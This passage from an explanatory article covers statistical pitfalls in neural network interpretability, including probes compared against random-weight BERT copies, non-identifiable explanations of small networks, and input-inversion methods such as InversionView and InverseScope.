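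The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tested each one separately. It counted a voxel as active if random noise would produce a result that strong less than once in a thousand tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. At that threshold, about eight voxels would pass by chance on average.

The researchers repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, and no active voxels remained, even when they made the corrected thresholds much more lenient. In a longer paper on the experiment, Bennett and colleagues reported that all the major software packages offered these corrections, but only 74% of the relevant fMRI articles published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them.

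### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks. They run a full analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question, such as one with random weights, and check whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

In one test, they trained a linear probe on the activations at each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on the trained model easily beat random guessing at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the probes on the random copies at any layer.

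A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still turns different words into different vectors, and the probe can learn from labelled reviews which vectors tend to go with praise. Since the probe itself learns this link, its success doesn't show that BERT computes sentiment, but the result doesn't show that BERT lacks the information either.

The same comparison can also support a finding. When Méloux and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained BERT did better than those of the random copies. They also used a small model, Pythia-160M, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's stored word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better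 by the end. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the word vectors, but the trained layers added some information.

Méloux and colleagues give a formula for testing an explanation against an alternative like this one. For a score such as a probe's accuracy, it estimates the probability of doing at least as well if the trained network were no different from the random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

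With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 5%. With 100, it is about 1%. Instead of randomising all the weights, a researcher might randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model, depending on which alternative they want to rule out.

They also want researchers to report how much an explanation changes with the data, the random seed and the analysis choices. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. They answer the possible objection that better methods would make these statistics unnecessary by pointing out that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time.

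### Several explanations for the same record

More data would not settle every dispute, because several explanations can fit all the data equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. In a small example from Méloux and colleagues, a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who set B to zero would find that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and another who set A to zero could find the same for B.

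| Explanation | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs (the first two columns of results), all three explanations match the network. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are equally simple. When one unit is forced to 1 while X is 0, only the explanation that includes both units still matches the network. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish the explanations.

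*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

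They also worked in the other direction, choosing two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They changed the values there and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements. Causal tests therefore don't guarantee a single explanation.

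The number of interpretations grew quickly with network size. The median network had 38 interpretations of this logic-gate kind with two neurons in each hidden layer, and 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, although the reduction levelled off after four functions. A language model uses the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, which may rule out many interpretations, but it is far too large for anyone to count them.

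If two explanations predict the same effects for every change that an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. But their predictions may differ for a new kind of input, and then it matters which is right. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

### Which inputs could have produced an activation?

Asking which other inputs would have produced nearly the same activation can help avoid settling on an explanation too early. In the earlier toy network, a value of −0.5 on the first neuron fitted concept B and concept C equally well, so listing both is more accurate than guessing one.

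Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, do this for the vectors inside transformers. For a recorded activation z, they look for the set of inputs x that satisfy

distance(f(x), z) ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the activation that x produces at the same place in the model and ε is a chosen tolerance. Whatever these inputs have in common is the information that the activation carries. There are far too many possible inputs to check them all, so the researchers train a second model to suggest likely ones. They then run each suggestion through the original model and keep those that come close enough.

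One experiment used a small transformer trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", for example, it should answer 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. Another string asked about "g", which appeared three times. Before the first MLP, the inputs with matching activations all asked about "g", but some contained four of them. After the MLP, only inputs with three matched. By the next layer, at the colon, strings with three of some other letter matched too, because the activation still carried the count but had mostly lost the letter, which was no longer needed to produce the answer.

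The method also explained errors in a small model that adds three-digit numbers. The activations used for the first digit of the answer reliably encoded the hundreds digits and whether the tens would carry over, but not whether the ones would. This matters in a sum such as 362 + 438, where the tens carry only because the ones do. The model may write 7 as the first digit instead of 8. According to Huang and colleagues, this gap accounted for all of the model's mistakes, so the analysis identified the kind of sum the model was likely to get wrong.

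*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extended the approach to models with up to 7 billion parameters. In its example, if "Mary is a doctor" and "Alice is a doctor" produce activations similar to that of "John is a doctor," but "John hates apples" does not, the activation probably represents the profession and not the name. The paper scores a proposed feature by the share of matching inputs in which that feature is the same as in the original. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, 3.5% of its generator's suggestions fell outside the tolerance, compared with 10.2% for the older method.

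They used the score to study how Google's Gemma-2-2B learns to translate from examples in the prompt. From around layer 13, the output of the attention layers carried information about which translation task the examples showed, but information about the word to translate became prominent only from layer 16. An activation taken between those layers would therefore contain some information about the task but little about the answer.

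The analyst's expectations can affect the results of both methods. Huang and colleagues adjusted the tolerance until the matching inputs shared a coherent concept, and a different tolerance could have led them to a broader or narrower one. Luo and colleagues train their generator on inputs from a particular task, such as sentences about two people and a gift. The choice of training inputs works like the starting probability in Bayes' rule, because an input the generator never produces can't appear among the explanations. Their method is also reliable only for inputs of a few dozen tokens.

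### Where the comparison with the brain fails

A brain scan measures activity in regions that each contain many cells, whereas researchers can record every value in an artificial network. That complete record is far more informative than one activation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, for standard transformers with smooth activation functions, random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing exactly the same final vector at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no matches.

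They can also recover the prompt in practice if they have one layer's vectors for every token. Each vector depends only on the text up to that point, so their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first recorded vector, then does the same for each later token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the problem has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. A single neuron's value, by contrast, may fit a vast number of prompts. The proof also does not cover rounding, which can make different vectors identical.

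In most interpretability work, the analyst has the prompt and can read what it is about. It is harder to tell whether the neuron that fires in 90% of passages on a topic affected the answer when it fired, and Bayes' rule can't determine that from firing rates. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that in vision networks, how selectively a unit responds was a poor predictor of how much the task depends on it.

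An analyst studying a network can run the same prompt again and change only one neuron. If the prompt and the change are fully specified, the effect of the change on the output probabilities has one correct value, and the analyst can measure it directly. A brain imaging researcher can't return a person's brain to exactly the same state and repeat the last second with one cell silenced.

Setting one unit to zero can still fail to reveal its role if the unit has a backup. In the network where A and B both copy X, setting A to zero doesn't change the output. But if the analyst sets both units to zero, the output changes from 1 to 0, and restoring A alone returns it to 1.
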